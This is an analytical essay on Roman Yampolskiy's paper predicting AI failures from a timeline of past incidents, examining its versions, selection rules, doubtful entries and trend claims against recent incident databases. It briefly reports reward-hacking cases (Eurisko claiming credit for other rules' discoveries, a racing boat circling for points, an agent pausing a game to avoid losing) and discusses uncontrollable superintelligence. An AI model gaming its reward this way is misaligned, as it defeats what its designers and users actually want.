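# Roman Yampolskiy's list of past AI failures and what it predicts

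## The paper and its four claims

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, where he founded the Cyber Security Lab. He wrote his doctoral thesis on intrusion detection, which means detecting break-ins to computers, and since about 2010 he has also written on AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI from doing harm. *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018) combines the two subjects. He lists dated AI failures since the 1950s, predicts that such failures will become more frequent and more serious as AI systems grow more capable, and argues that a single failure of a powerful enough system could make recovery impossible.

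### Terms

The article defines an AI failure as any occasion on which an AI does not reach an acceptable level of performance. This includes both a joke-writing program that isn't funny and a car that kills its driver. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) later borrowed a stricter definition from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which a system fails when it cannot perform its expected function for a specified time under specified conditions. Her definition measures the system against a specification instead of someone's idea of what is acceptable.

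A narrow AI is built for one kind of task and needs major redesign to do another. Yampolskiy's examples are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which cannot sort mail, and IBM's quiz-playing Watson, which cannot drive a car. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) can move between domains as a person can. A person might work as a cook, then a driver, then a babysitter, with some teaching in between but no rebuilding. A superintelligence is far more capable than people in nearly every domain. Scott and Yampolskiy add that thinking speed alone might be enough to produce one, and they regard it as fairly uncontroversial that AGI, once built, would lead to superintelligence. The argument relies on that step because it moves quickly from AGI to superintelligence.

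### From preprint to book

The text exists in at least four versions. The first, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), appeared in October 2016 as a preprint (a paper posted online before a journal publishes it). Its second author, "M. S. Spellchecker", is a joke, listed with a Microsoft email address and the street address of the company's headquarters. This version opens with a list of AI achievements from 2004 to 2016 and forecasts by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and its list of AI failures has 16 entries.

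The journal *foresight* published a reworked version online on 27 November 2018 and in its issue of 11 March 2019, so citations give either year. Spellchecker is no longer in the byline, though the abstract still refers to "the authors". The list had grown to what Scott and Yampolskiy call "several dozen failures". In the preprint, Yampolskiy had proposed, without proof, a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", according to which every security system eventually fails, and if yours hasn't, "just wait longer". In the article he calls it a "Thesis", but he and Scott were still calling it a theorem in July 2019.

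The biggest cut was the preprint's long conclusion, in which Yampolskiy argued that nobody can build a safe AGI. "All of the steps on the path are simply impossible", he wrote. He argued that human values are inconsistent and keep changing, so nobody can understand them well enough to program them in. Even with a fixed set of values, he wrote, nobody could verify that a machine that rewrites itself would keep them. He thought the most anyone could achieve was a "probabilistically safe system". He did not think a ban on AGI could work either, since falling hardware costs might let a small team build one in a garage, and he suggested that narrow AI could supply most of the benefits. The conclusion's last paragraph compares the problem of controlling AI with God's problem of controlling people. The article keeps the more limited claim that no safety system is perfect.

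In July 2020 the news site Mind Matters ran a shortened version, *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*. It is closer to the preprint than to the article, with the Kurzweil opening restored and a list of 20 failures, the preprint's 16 plus four more, none later than 2016. The shortened version includes the forecast of more and worse failures and a remark that AGI might threaten humanity's existence, but it omits the cybersecurity section and the reasoning about why people would have only one chance.

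Yampolskiy used the material again in chapter 8, "Accidents", of *AI Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). The chapter keeps the comparison with cybersecurity and has a subsection on preventing failures. Two other chapters develop the themes of the discarded conclusion at much greater length, one on why people cannot verify advanced AI and the other on why they cannot control it. The chapter on control spends at most about a page on past AI failures, as one of fifteen kinds of evidence from AI safety research. Yampolskiy's preface to the 2018 essay collection he edited on AI safety and security may be a fifth version, since a reviewer describes it as a history of AI "with a focus on its failures".

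### The claims

Four claims run through these versions, and all four are in the article's abstract.

1. AI failures become more frequent as AI becomes more capable. In the abstract Yampolskiy predicts that "the frequency and the seriousness of future AI failures will steadily increase".
2. They also become more severe. The preprint and the reprint have the sharper wording here: failures will increase in "frequency and severity proportionate to AIs' capability".
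3. No safety system is perfect, so nobody can eliminate failures. "Every security system will eventually fail", the abstract runs.
4. A single failure of a superintelligence "may cause a catastrophic event without a chance for recovery".

When Yampolskiy writes "steadily increase," he commits only to a direction. "Proportionate" is a stronger claim, closer to a law under which twice the capability would bring twice the failures, but he offers no unit for measuring capability. He also doesn't define frequency in the preprint or the abstract. It could mean the number of failures or the failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by exposure, meaning how much people use the system (miles driven, say, or number of users). The number can rise while the rate falls. For example, if self-driving cars cover ten times as many miles and have five times as many crashes, the crash rate halves.

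In the later paper *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) write that accidents are becoming more common as AI technologies "increase in capability and ubiquity". This blurs the earlier claim about capability further by adding ubiquity as a second cause. Ubiquity is a form of exposure, and it could produce more accidents even if capability stayed the same.

Claim 4 is hedged with "may", as it is in the abstract. Yampolskiy is less careful in the preprint, where he also writes, without the hedge, that with an AGI safety system "you only have one chance to succeed". He says that failures of *general* AI have a fundamentally different impact, but explains this by what a *superintelligent* system might do. A machine that could cook, drive and mind children about as well as an average person would count as AGI, and it is not obvious that people couldn't recover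 from its first mistake. The explanation works for AGI only if AGI turns into superintelligence, as Scott and Yampolskiy expect.

### Two standards of safety

Yampolskiy brings claims 3 and 4 together in a contrast with cybersecurity, his old field. People who work in cybersecurity try to reduce the number of successful attacks, but they expect some to succeed. On his account, they can accept this because the damage is usually tolerable (somebody loses money or privacy, occasionally a life) and tends to be partial. A thief steals some of the data, then the defenders close the hole and do better next time. He considers the safety failures of narrow AI similarly moderate.

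Yampolskiy thinks this tolerance has to end with superintelligence, because people who fail to control such a system cannot count on a second attempt. So he defines the goal of AI safety as zero successful attacks. A defence that cut successful break-ins from a hundred a year to one would be a great success in cybersecurity but would still fall short of this goal. The attacks may come from the machine itself as well as from hackers, since Yampolskiy treats AI safety as at least partly an adversarial field. Scott and Yampolskiy therefore describe AI safety as an extreme subset of cybersecurity.

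Together, the two claims imply that the field cannot reach its goal of zero successful attacks. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing in the abstract that "such a level of performance is unachievable". He still thinks that AI safety can improve by borrowing ideas from cybersecurity. He adds in the preprint that if narrow AI and AGI fall under different standards, somebody has to be able to tell which projects might turn into AGI, and he calls this an open problem of fundamental importance.

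### What rests on the list

Claim 1 depends most directly on the list. Yampolskiy finds an "exponential trend" in the dates of the entries and extends it to future systems.

Claim 2 is less closely connected to the list. Each entry in the preprint's list has a year and a one-line description, usually with a footnote, but no rating of the harm. Scott and Yampolskiy later described the timeline as showing exponential growth in severity as well as frequency, which is a stronger claim than the preprint made. For severity, the preprint relies on the definition of AGI rather than on the list. An AGI could do everything that narrow systems do, so it could fail in all the ways they fail. It could also fail through combinations of those failures, and in new ways that no narrow system can. The forecast also includes "premeditated" incidents, in which someone deliberately makes an AI malevolent. The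 list cannot support that part, because Yampolskiy left out intentional failures.

He gives two arguments for claim 3. In the first, he generalizes from the listed failures of narrow AI that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." The second draws on the wider history of security, including picked locks, escaped prisoners, forged signatures and hijacked aeroplanes, and leads to the Theorem (later Thesis). The preprint makes the two statements in separate sections, but Scott and Yampolskiy merge them, presenting the Theorem as a codified form of the remark about X. However, the first argument is about systems that fail at their own task, while the second is about barriers that someone or something gets past. A spam filter that blocks a wedding invitation, for example, has failed at its task without anyone getting past a barrier.

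Claim 4 rests only on the argument about second chances. The list doesn't support the claim, because none of the failures on it involved a superintelligence and people could recover from all of them.

### The first data set?

The article's abstract describes the work as "a first attempt to assemble a public data set of AI failures", a claim that is absent from the preprint's abstract.

The preprint's own references include some of the earlier work it competes with. In 2006 the AAAI, a scholarly society for AI research, held a symposium called *What Went Wrong and Why*, and a workshop of the same name followed in 2008. The papers are largely post-mortems. One from 2006 reviews the problems with Electric Elves, a team of software assistants, and another draws lessons from experiments in detecting insider threats. Yampolskiy uses several of the papers as sources for entries in his list. His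 references date one of them, Carl Hewitt's on the development of logic programming, to 1958, but it comes from the 2008 workshop. So AI researchers had been discussing their failures in public for a decade, but in essays that a reader would have had to search for cases. The preprint also cites an earlier thread on the web forum LessWrong that collected examples of AIs behaving badly, which is closer to a data set.

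The RISKS Digest, an online forum on the dangers of computer systems, is much older. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, has moderated it since August 1985 for a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery. His index to the first volume, Neumann (1986), in *RISKS-1.46*, shows that the first issue already included a collection of computer-related incidents and that the second, four weeks later, had an item on "Risks in AI Diagnostic Aids". Neumann (1995), in *Computer-Related Risks*, turned the material into a book with a section on robotics and safety. He also kept a public list, Neumann (2000), *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems*. A copy survives from November 2000, and by January 2015 the list ran to dozens of pages of one-line summaries. Each summary has symbols for what happened, such as an exclamation mark for a death, an asterisk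 for a danger to life and a dollar sign for lost money. These symbols give a rough measure of severity, which the preprint's list lacks.

The 2015 version has a section headed "Robots and Artificial Intelligence" with just under thirty items, hardly any of which are about AI in Yampolskiy's sense. The items include factory robots that killed workers, a delivery robot that blocked a hospital lift, and a robotic car park that trapped hundreds of cars when its software licence expired. Two items do involve supposedly intelligent machines. In one, a Chinese "AI" computer electrocutes its builder, and in the other, a chess computer electrocutes a man who had beaten it. Neumann marks both as bogus and credits them to the *Weekly World News*.

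Yampolskiy knew Neumann's work by 2019, when he and Scott called Neumann's classification of the causes of computer failure "too broad in some respects and too narrow in others". A narrower boast would hold up better against these predecessors, namely that he drew up an early dated list confined to failures he traces to a system's intelligence. Neumann's list includes a 1981 report that a Kawasaki robot killed a Japanese mechanic. In a footnote to the preprint, Yampolskiy mentions what is almost certainly the same death, that of Kenji Urada, but excludes it on the ground that the robot's intelligence did not cause it. Whether Yampolskiy was first therefore depends on how well he can separate failures caused by a system's intelligence from other failures, and he concedes in the preprint that this distinction can break down. On the most extreme reading, he writes, any software with even an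 "if statement" is narrow AI and all its bugs are AI failures. On that reading, Neumann had been publishing a data set of AI failures for some thirty years.

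## How the list was compiled and what its entries show

### How Yampolskiy chose the entries

Yampolskiy gives his rules for what counts as an AI failure just above the timeline. In the preprint, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker include only "failures of intended intelligence", meaning mistakes by the very ability that the designers were trying to build. For example, a translation program that produces a wrong sentence qualifies, but one that crashes because the disk is full does not. The Mind Matters reprint is more explicit, ruling out "bugs in code or mistakes in design". Yampolskiy also leaves out failures caused by hacking or other intentional acts. He records only the first occurrence of each kind of failure, although he notes that the same problems often return in later years.

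Yampolskiy doesn't explain how he searched for cases, or how different two failures must be to count as separate kinds. The preprint's acknowledgements and footnotes give some clues about how he found cases. He thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for examples, and all ten entries from 2015 and 2016 cite a web page from the year of the event (nine news stories and a Google blog post). For the six older entries, he cites two Wikipedia articles, a research paper, a journalist's profile of the program involved, a 2016 news story about a mistake from 2011, and a link to the wrong article.

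### What is on the list

The preprint's first entry, dated 1959, says that the General Problem Solver, a program meant to handle problems of every kind, "failed to solve real world problems". This is a limitation rather than an event, and the date is that of the program. The reprint adds Tale-Spin, a 1977 program that wrote "wrong" stories because it had so little common sense. The 1982 entry is Eurisko, a program for making discoveries. One of its rules of thumb raised its own score by taking credit for discoveries that other rules had made.

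Apart from a Soviet false alarm in 1983, the next entries are from the 2010s. In 2011 a digital assistant took the request "call me an ambulance" as an instruction to address the user as Ambulance. In 2013 image-recognition networks identified objects in pictures of noise. In 2015 image-tagging software labelled black people as gorillas. The entries for 2016 include a program for predicting reoffending that "acted racist", a patrol robot that ran into a child, and a self-driving car that hit a truck, killing the car's occupant. They also include the Go program AlphaGo's loss of one game in a match it won, which counts because Yampolskiy's definition of failure doesn't require harm.

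Yampolskiy divides failures into mistakes during learning and mistakes during performance. In a learning failure, the system learns something that correlates with what its designers wanted. One program that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a target rode in circles around it because that also earned rewards. Another paused a game to avoid losing. A simulated footballer repeatedly touched the ball to collect its reward for possession. In a performance failure, the system goes wrong in use. The split is hard to apply because people often discover a learning failure only when the system is in use. The gorilla labels presumably came from faulty learning, but people discovered them in a finished product.

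The preprint refers readers to Yampolskiy's earlier taxonomy for the causes of performance failures. Its three broad headings are deliberate human acts, engineering mistakes, and the system's surroundings. His selection rules exclude failures caused by deliberate acts from the list of failures. The *foresight* article gives a longer list of causes, including biased or unrepresentative data, too little testing under rare conditions, a lack of common sense, and letting users control what a system learns.

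### Checking entries against the rules

Several entries break the list's rules. The clearest example is from 2015, when a robot for handling car parts at a Volkswagen plant grabbed a worker and crushed him against a metal plate. Yampolskiy excludes Kenji Urada's death because the robot's intelligence was not at fault, but he never explains why the Volkswagen robot was different. Scott and Yampolskiy later grouped the 2015 death with other factory accidents that they attributed to a "lack of consideration for humans sharing the same location as machines". The death was also not the first of its kind, since Urada died 34 years earlier.

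The 2016 entry "Game NPCs designed unauthorized superweapons" concerns the non-player characters (NPCs) in the space game *Elite Dangerous*. Yampolskiy cites Kotaku UK's *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016). The article later quotes the developer's community manager, who said that "some form of networking issue" had apparently let the characters combine the properties of different weapons, so that a rail gun might fire as fast as a pulse laser. If so, the characters did not design the weapons, and the cause was the kind of bug that Yampolskiy excludes.

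Yampolskiy blames AI trading software for the "trillion dollar flash crash" of 2010, in which the Dow Jones index dropped about 9% for 36 minutes. His footnote leads to a Gawker article about the program for predicting reoffending, which he also cites, correctly, for that program. He links to an account of the crash elsewhere in the preprint. A bigger problem is that the crash may at least partly break the rule against intentional causes. Scott and Yampolskiy code it as both accidental and malicious, because the trading programs could not cope with large trades that someone had placed strategically.

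The article's list also includes The DAO, an investment fund that ran on blockchain code instead of human managers. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in that code to drain a large part of the money. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, files Futurism's *The Failure of The DAO* (2016) under the heading "The DAO Hack", and being a hack is enough to disqualify the event from the list. It is also hard to find any intelligence in the system that could have failed, because the code carried out the instructions it contained.

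It is less clear whether Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, belongs on the list. Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter and became abusive within hours. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some of its users, which would make the cause intentional, but Scott and Yampolskiy code the failure as accidental. Yampolskiy's rule against intentional causes, as he states it, would exclude Tay. Tay probably still belongs on the list, because its users corrupted it through conversation, which its designers intended it to learn from, and the article lists user control over learning as a cause of failure.

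The Soviet false alarm of 1983 is a doubtful entry for other reasons. A satellite warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Few people would call the system AI, though it did fail at the recognition task it was built for. It also wasn't the first failure of its kind, since an American radar station in Greenland had reported a missile attack in October 1960 after detecting the rising moon.

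Three of the preprint's sixteen entries fairly clearly break a rule (the factory death, the superweapons and the flash crash), and two more arguably do.

### Stories and dates

Yampolskiy gives the tank story as a "frequently cited example" of a learning failure in his text, but doesn't include it on the timeline. In the story, researchers train a neural network to pick out photographs with tanks in them, and later find that it has learned to recognise something in the background, such as the weather. Gwern collected many versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that it probably never happened. In *Detecting Tanks*, jefftk pointed out that even the earliest tellers he knew of called it a legend or "possibly apocryphal", though a commenter later found a 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall that might be the original.

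The LessWrong post *Machine learning and unintended consequences* quotes an email from the computer scientist Ed Fredkin, who remembers attending a talk, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. He recalls standing up at the end and saying that the tank picture was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to tell sunny from cloudy. If his memory is right, the experiment took place, but he was guessing that the network had failed in this way.

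The AI Incident Database's *Image Classification of Battle Tanks* calls the story "potentially apocryphal" but dates it to 20 September 2011. The date seems to come from Gwern's page, which the database also dates to 2011. A plot of the database by year would therefore put this mid-twentieth-century story in the 2010s.

Yampolskiy's list also has problems with dates. The article's earliest entry, from 1958, is about advice software that deduced inconsistent sentences. Its source is the misdated paper by Hewitt (2008), *Development of Logic Programming*. The entry probably refers to John McCarthy's Advice Taker, proposed in 1958. If so, the year is right for the idea, but the Advice Taker was then only a proposal and could not have deduced anything.

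Even the best entries have this problem. The reprint's list for 2015 includes a medical system that "classified patients with asthma as lower risk", but the episode dates from the mid-1990s. Rich Caruana and colleagues retold it in a 2015 paper, which Yampolskiy cites. The case is a clear failure of intended intelligence. The system learned from hospital records of pneumonia patients, in which people with asthma died less often because doctors gave them more intensive care. A hospital that followed the prediction would have sent home some of the patients who most needed help.

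The 2016 boat race is an equally sound example. OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for its score in a racing game, and the program steered its boat in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the course. The failure occurred because the score was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted, not because of a bug or a hacker. But it closely resembles the case of the bicycle circling its target, which Yampolskiy describes a page earlier and cites to a 1998 paper. Under his first-occurrence rule, the bicycle should have been listed instead.

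Another weak entry, from 2017, doesn't meet even his broad definition of failure. Janelle Shane, an AI researcher, trained a neural network on 240 Christmas carols and published the odd results. When the editors of the AI Incident Database (2022) moved several former incidents into a lesser category called "issues", they included the carols, explaining: "Was designed to be humorous and is in fact humorous." The program did what its maker hoped, so its performance was acceptable. The editors also moved the news story that Yampolskiy cites for the ambulance mistake. The story was mainly about a 2016 language contest, and they treated it as a finding about weak technology, not an event that harmed anyone. That decision doesn't count against Yampolskiy, whose definition doesn't require harm.

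### The classification of 2019

Scott and Yampolskiy tried to put such cases in order. They give each failure a set of codes for four properties:

- its consequences, by type (physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural) and by whether they fall on individuals, corporations or communities
- agency, from accidental through negligent and intentional to malicious
- preventability, from trivial to impossible
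- the stage of the product's life at which the problem entered, from concept to decommissioning

The agency codes are the most useful addition because they turn the original yes-or-no rule about intent into a scale. "Negligent", for instance, means that the designers did not foresee the failure but could have. This category covers the death involving the Volkswagen robot, which the original list could only include or leave out. Scott and Yampolskiy admit that their coding of agency and preventability is partly subjective, and they don't report having anyone else code the same cases to check agreement.

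The scheme does not measure severity, so counting codes cannot show whether AI failures are getting worse. A single code covers physical harm to an individual, from inconvenience to death. The Volkswagen death therefore has the same consequence code as the ambulance mistake and a Roomba that spread dog mess around a house, though the Roomba also has a code for financial loss.

Scott and Yampolskiy also drop most of the original selection rules. They "cast a wide net" because the meaning of AI keeps shifting, and they include hacked scooters, a design flaw in Intel's chips, and a digital exchange that lost $137 million when the only person with the master password died. They also count Chinese censorship software that works as intended, because many Western observers would consider its effects harmful. This use of "failure" differs greatly from the definition they borrow from Leveson at the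 start. They don't attempt a timeline, since nearly all their examples come from 2016 to 2019.

### The exponential trend

In the preprint, Yampolskiy writes that the timeline "has an exponential trend", but he fits no curve to its few entries and gives no growth rate.

| Period | Preprint, 2016 | Mind Matters reprint, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1 | 1 |
| 1960s | 0 | 0 |
| 1970s | 0 | 1 |
| 1980s | 2 | 2 |
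| 1990s | 0 | 0 |
| 2000s | 0 | 0 |
| 2010–2014 | 3 | 3 |
| 2015–2016 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 16 | 20 |

A quantity that grows exponentially takes the same time to double however large it gets. The preprint's running total of failures takes 23 years to go from one to two, 28 years to go from two to four, about five years to reach eight, and about one more year to reach sixteen. The total grows slowly for decades, then quickly in the two years before Yampolskiy posted the paper. Sixteen points are too few to determine the type of curve, but they don't look much like a single exponential.

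The reprint adds another interpretation of the dates, that they point implicitly to "AI Winter", the periods when funding and interest in AI collapsed. However, the gap between 1983 and 2010 is much longer than any AI winter, and Yampolskiy could have partly filled it with the bicycle and football examples from his own text, which he cites to papers from 1998 and 1999. Scott and Yampolskiy later described other examples from the gap. In 1994, simulated creatures meant to evolve ways of moving fast grew tall and fell over instead. In 1997, a program won at a form of noughts and crosses by asking for moves so far away that its opponents' programs crashed.

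By the time of the article, Yampolskiy had looked further back, partly through the AAAI papers, and the number of pre-2010 entries had risen from three to eleven. Adding those eight entries to the preprint would have put 11 of its 24 entries before 2010, instead of 3 of 16. The eight failures had already happened when he compiled the preprint, so at least part of its gap between early and recent entries reflects where he had looked.

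He was also collecting from friends and the news in 2016, and people remember a recent chatbot failure more easily than a program from 1988. Press coverage adds to the effect. The AI Incident Database's entry *Game AI System Produces Imbalanced Game* holds eleven reports on the *Elite Dangerous* glitch, which hurt nobody, and several of the headlines use "superweapons" or a similar term. One of the eleven is a roundup of the ten worst AI failures of 2016 by the news site TechRepublic, which drew partly on Yampolskiy's list. He had taken the glitch from the press, TechRepublic then took it from him, and its article counts as a further report in the database.

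Yampolskiy lists only the first occurrence of each kind of failure, so a mistake that happens ten thousand times adds no more to the curve than one that happens once. The curve therefore shows how fast he found new kinds of failure, but his forecast is about how often AI systems fail. In principle the rule should lower the recent numbers, since later cases are more likely to repeat something already on the list, but whether it does depends on how finely he divides the kinds. He counts the gorilla labels, the reoffending program and the beauty contest whose AI judge marked down dark-skinned contestants as three kinds of failure. If he had counted them as one kind, racial bias, the reprint's total for 2015 and 2016 would have been eleven instead of thirteen.

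### What critics have said, and the best defence

Papers that criticise the list directly are hard to find. Sean McGregor, who introduced the AI Incident Database, comes closest in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021). He cites the *foresight* article and Scott and Yampolskiy as examples of research by case study, and adds that researchers "presently lack the capacity to track AI incidents at the population level". For example, he says it is difficult to show how the rate of incidents involving policing changes over time. The exponential trend is also a population-level claim, though McGregor doesn't mention it. He is harsher about some other people's lists on Google Docs and GitHub, which he finds incomplete and representative of individual viewpoints. That criticism would fit Yampolskiy's list too, though McGregor doesn't apply it there. He is not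 an opponent of Yampolskiy, whom his acknowledgements name first among the people who submitted incidents to the database.

The best defence of the list is that Yampolskiy never presented it as a random sample. He calls it curated, and a rule of one entry per kind makes sense for a catalogue of the ways AI can fail, since one good example of each is enough. The boat race shows that a system can collect its reward without doing its job, and the asthma model shows that a system can learn a dangerous rule from accurate records, regardless of when either happened. A few bad entries do much less damage to a catalogue than to a trend based on sixteen points.

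In an example from McGregor's paper, a product manager planning a recommendation system for children could search the database and find Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos. The manager could then write requirements to prevent a repeat. Yampolskiy submitted that incident, and it matches one of the 2015 entries on his list.

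## Whether failures have become more frequent and more severe

Yampolskiy's first two claims are forecasts that can now be tested against several years of records. The largest public collections list incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, so they omit harmless failures such as AlphaGo's lost game. But they include repeats, which Yampolskiy left off his list.

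### Two databases

People submit news reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part for the event to count. Stanford HAI judges in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that this process produces good records but is slow and biased towards English-language media and prominent events. According to the report, the database had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

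The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses software to find harmful or potentially harmful AI events in the news. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service sorts more than 150,000 articles a day into events. Language models then pick out the AI events that caused harm, which the OECD calls incidents, and those that could plausibly lead to harm, which it calls hazards. Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. By mid-September 2026 the OECD listed roughly 17,000 incidents and hazards in all.

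Two features of the OECD's method make its trend harder to interpret. In November 2024, the OECD changed how it classifies events, and it has been relabelling the older ones since. It also adds articles to an event for only four days. It is likely to record later articles as a separate event, so it may count a long-running story more than once.

The AI Incident Database has grown even faster in 2026. Daniel Atherton writes a roundup of its new entries every three months. The table combines the ranges of incident numbers from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) and the roundups of February, May and August 2026 with the highest number on the database's front page on 16 November.

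| Period in which editors added the entries | New entries |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | about 210 |

These are the dates when editors added the entries, not when the events happened. The batch for May to July includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. It also has about fifteen entries from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

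### Counts and rates

The counts support claim 1 if "frequency" means the number of failures that somebody recorded. They can't show whether AI systems have become more likely to fail, because the count depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × failures per unit of exposure × share reported

Recorded incidents rose 55% between 2024 and 2025, from 233 to 362, but AI could have become either safer or more dangerous over that period. Suppose, for illustration, that the use of AI doubled and the share of failures reported stayed the same. The failure rate would then have fallen by about 22%, since 1.55 divided by 2 is about 0.78. If use doubled but the share reported dropped by 30%, the failure rate would have risen by about 11%.

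Mengesha, Owen and colleagues make the same three-way division in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). They add that a constant reporting bias distorts a trend less than a total, because it cancels out when years are compared. Press attention isn't constant, though. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), found that some kinds of harm took up a growing share of the coverage and others a shrinking share. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That comparison partly corrects for the growing attention to AI, but the number of articles about AI is a poor measure of how much people use it.

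The size of the increase also depends on whether one counts database entries or the conversations they describe. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. They estimated that the 2024 entries covered two such conversations and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025, a rise of at least five-thousandfold. Nearly all of the 2025 estimate must come from three entries that each describe many people at once, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

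### Self-driving cars and deepfakes

California offers a rare chance to check the database against better records. Companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads must report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the database's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025.

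The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues then borrowed a method from public health. They sorted every month into phases such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic", first using the database and then using California's reports. The two sets of labels matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, was 0.062. These figures may be a little off, since they count 85 months in a 74-month period.

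For December 2020 to November 2024, Abraham and colleagues could also divide incidents by miles driven. The raw count stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), meaning that if there were no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. They still conclude that growing deployment explains the incident counts, rather than growing risk. Their data show no sign that the crash rate rose, but are too sparse to establish that it fell. The incidents in this calculation also seem to come from the database, which they had just shown to be a poor guide to collisions.

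They had more success when they read the reports themselves. They excluded Teslas, because a human driver supervises them, and identified three turning points in California: the first recorded incident with a Waymo car in 2016, the first appearance of its rival Cruise in the database in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. They take this as evidence that experts can learn things from the database that a statistical model can't. But they already knew the industry's history, so a panel that didn't know it would be a better test.

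The pattern was different for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts how often people make deepfakes, so the researchers estimated this from the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving the weight of a bookmark every two years. They also used Google searches to adjust for public attention. The adjusted risk rose to a higher level in March 2022, about a year before the raw count of incidents surged, and stayed there for the remaining 43 months.

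That step persisted across many changes to the model's settings, but every version relied on GitHub bookmarks, which don't count people who make deepfakes with a commercial app or a website. Abraham and colleagues accept that the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use. With that reservation, deepfakes are the best evidence that the failure rate has risen and not just the number of failures, while self-driving cars provide no such evidence.

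### Incidents compared with use

The broadest attempt to estimate an incident rate comes from insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) presents an analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. It covers frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models and the products companies build on them. The analysts wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, so they built one index of incidents and another of use. For each index, they set every data series to 1 in 2023 and averaged the series.

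The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about harmful content and banned accounts. The use index combines the number of ChatGPT and Google Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on model access, which counts double. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years.

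To check that no single source produced this result, the analysts recalculated the ratio 45 times, once for each way of leaving out one or two of the data series. The ratio fell in 44 of them. The exception left out both the database and the lawsuits, so it relied on company disclosures that were mostly missing for 2023.

The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction. Relative to business spending alone, which grew 25-fold, incidents in the database fell by more than 90%. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. Trout and colleagues point out that three annual data points can't establish a trend, and that the incident index mixes actual harm with attempts that a company blocked. They suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of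 greater press attention. The whole decline would disappear if the share of incidents that got recorded had fallen fivefold in two years. That would be a very large change, but nobody has measured how much the share changed.

Stanford HAI reports a survey of business leaders that doesn't rely on press coverage. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This is consistent with a growing number of failures at affected companies, but it can't show that failures rose relative to use without figures for how much more those companies used AI.

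So the number of incidents has risen as Yampolskiy predicted, but the best general estimate suggests that the rate has fallen. He could reply that greater capability still leads to more failures because people use more capable AI more often. That is a reasonable defence of claim 1 as a forecast about the number of incidents, but it doesn't support the stronger idea that each use of a more capable system is more likely to go wrong.

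### Deliberate harm

Much of the recent growth comes from events that Yampolskiy's rules would exclude. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by cause. The share of incidents that someone caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also rose. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents.

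Atherton's batch for May to July 2026 has a similar mix. Of its 148 entries, he groups 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence and 12 under sexual imagery. Most of these 64 involve people using AI to deceive or abuse others.

The growth of deepfake fraud fits Yampolskiy's forecast, which included deliberate harm, but it can't show that a method based on a list of accidents works. It is also doubtful that these cases are AI failures in his sense, because a voice-cloning program that convinces a mother she is hearing her daughter does what the scammer intended.

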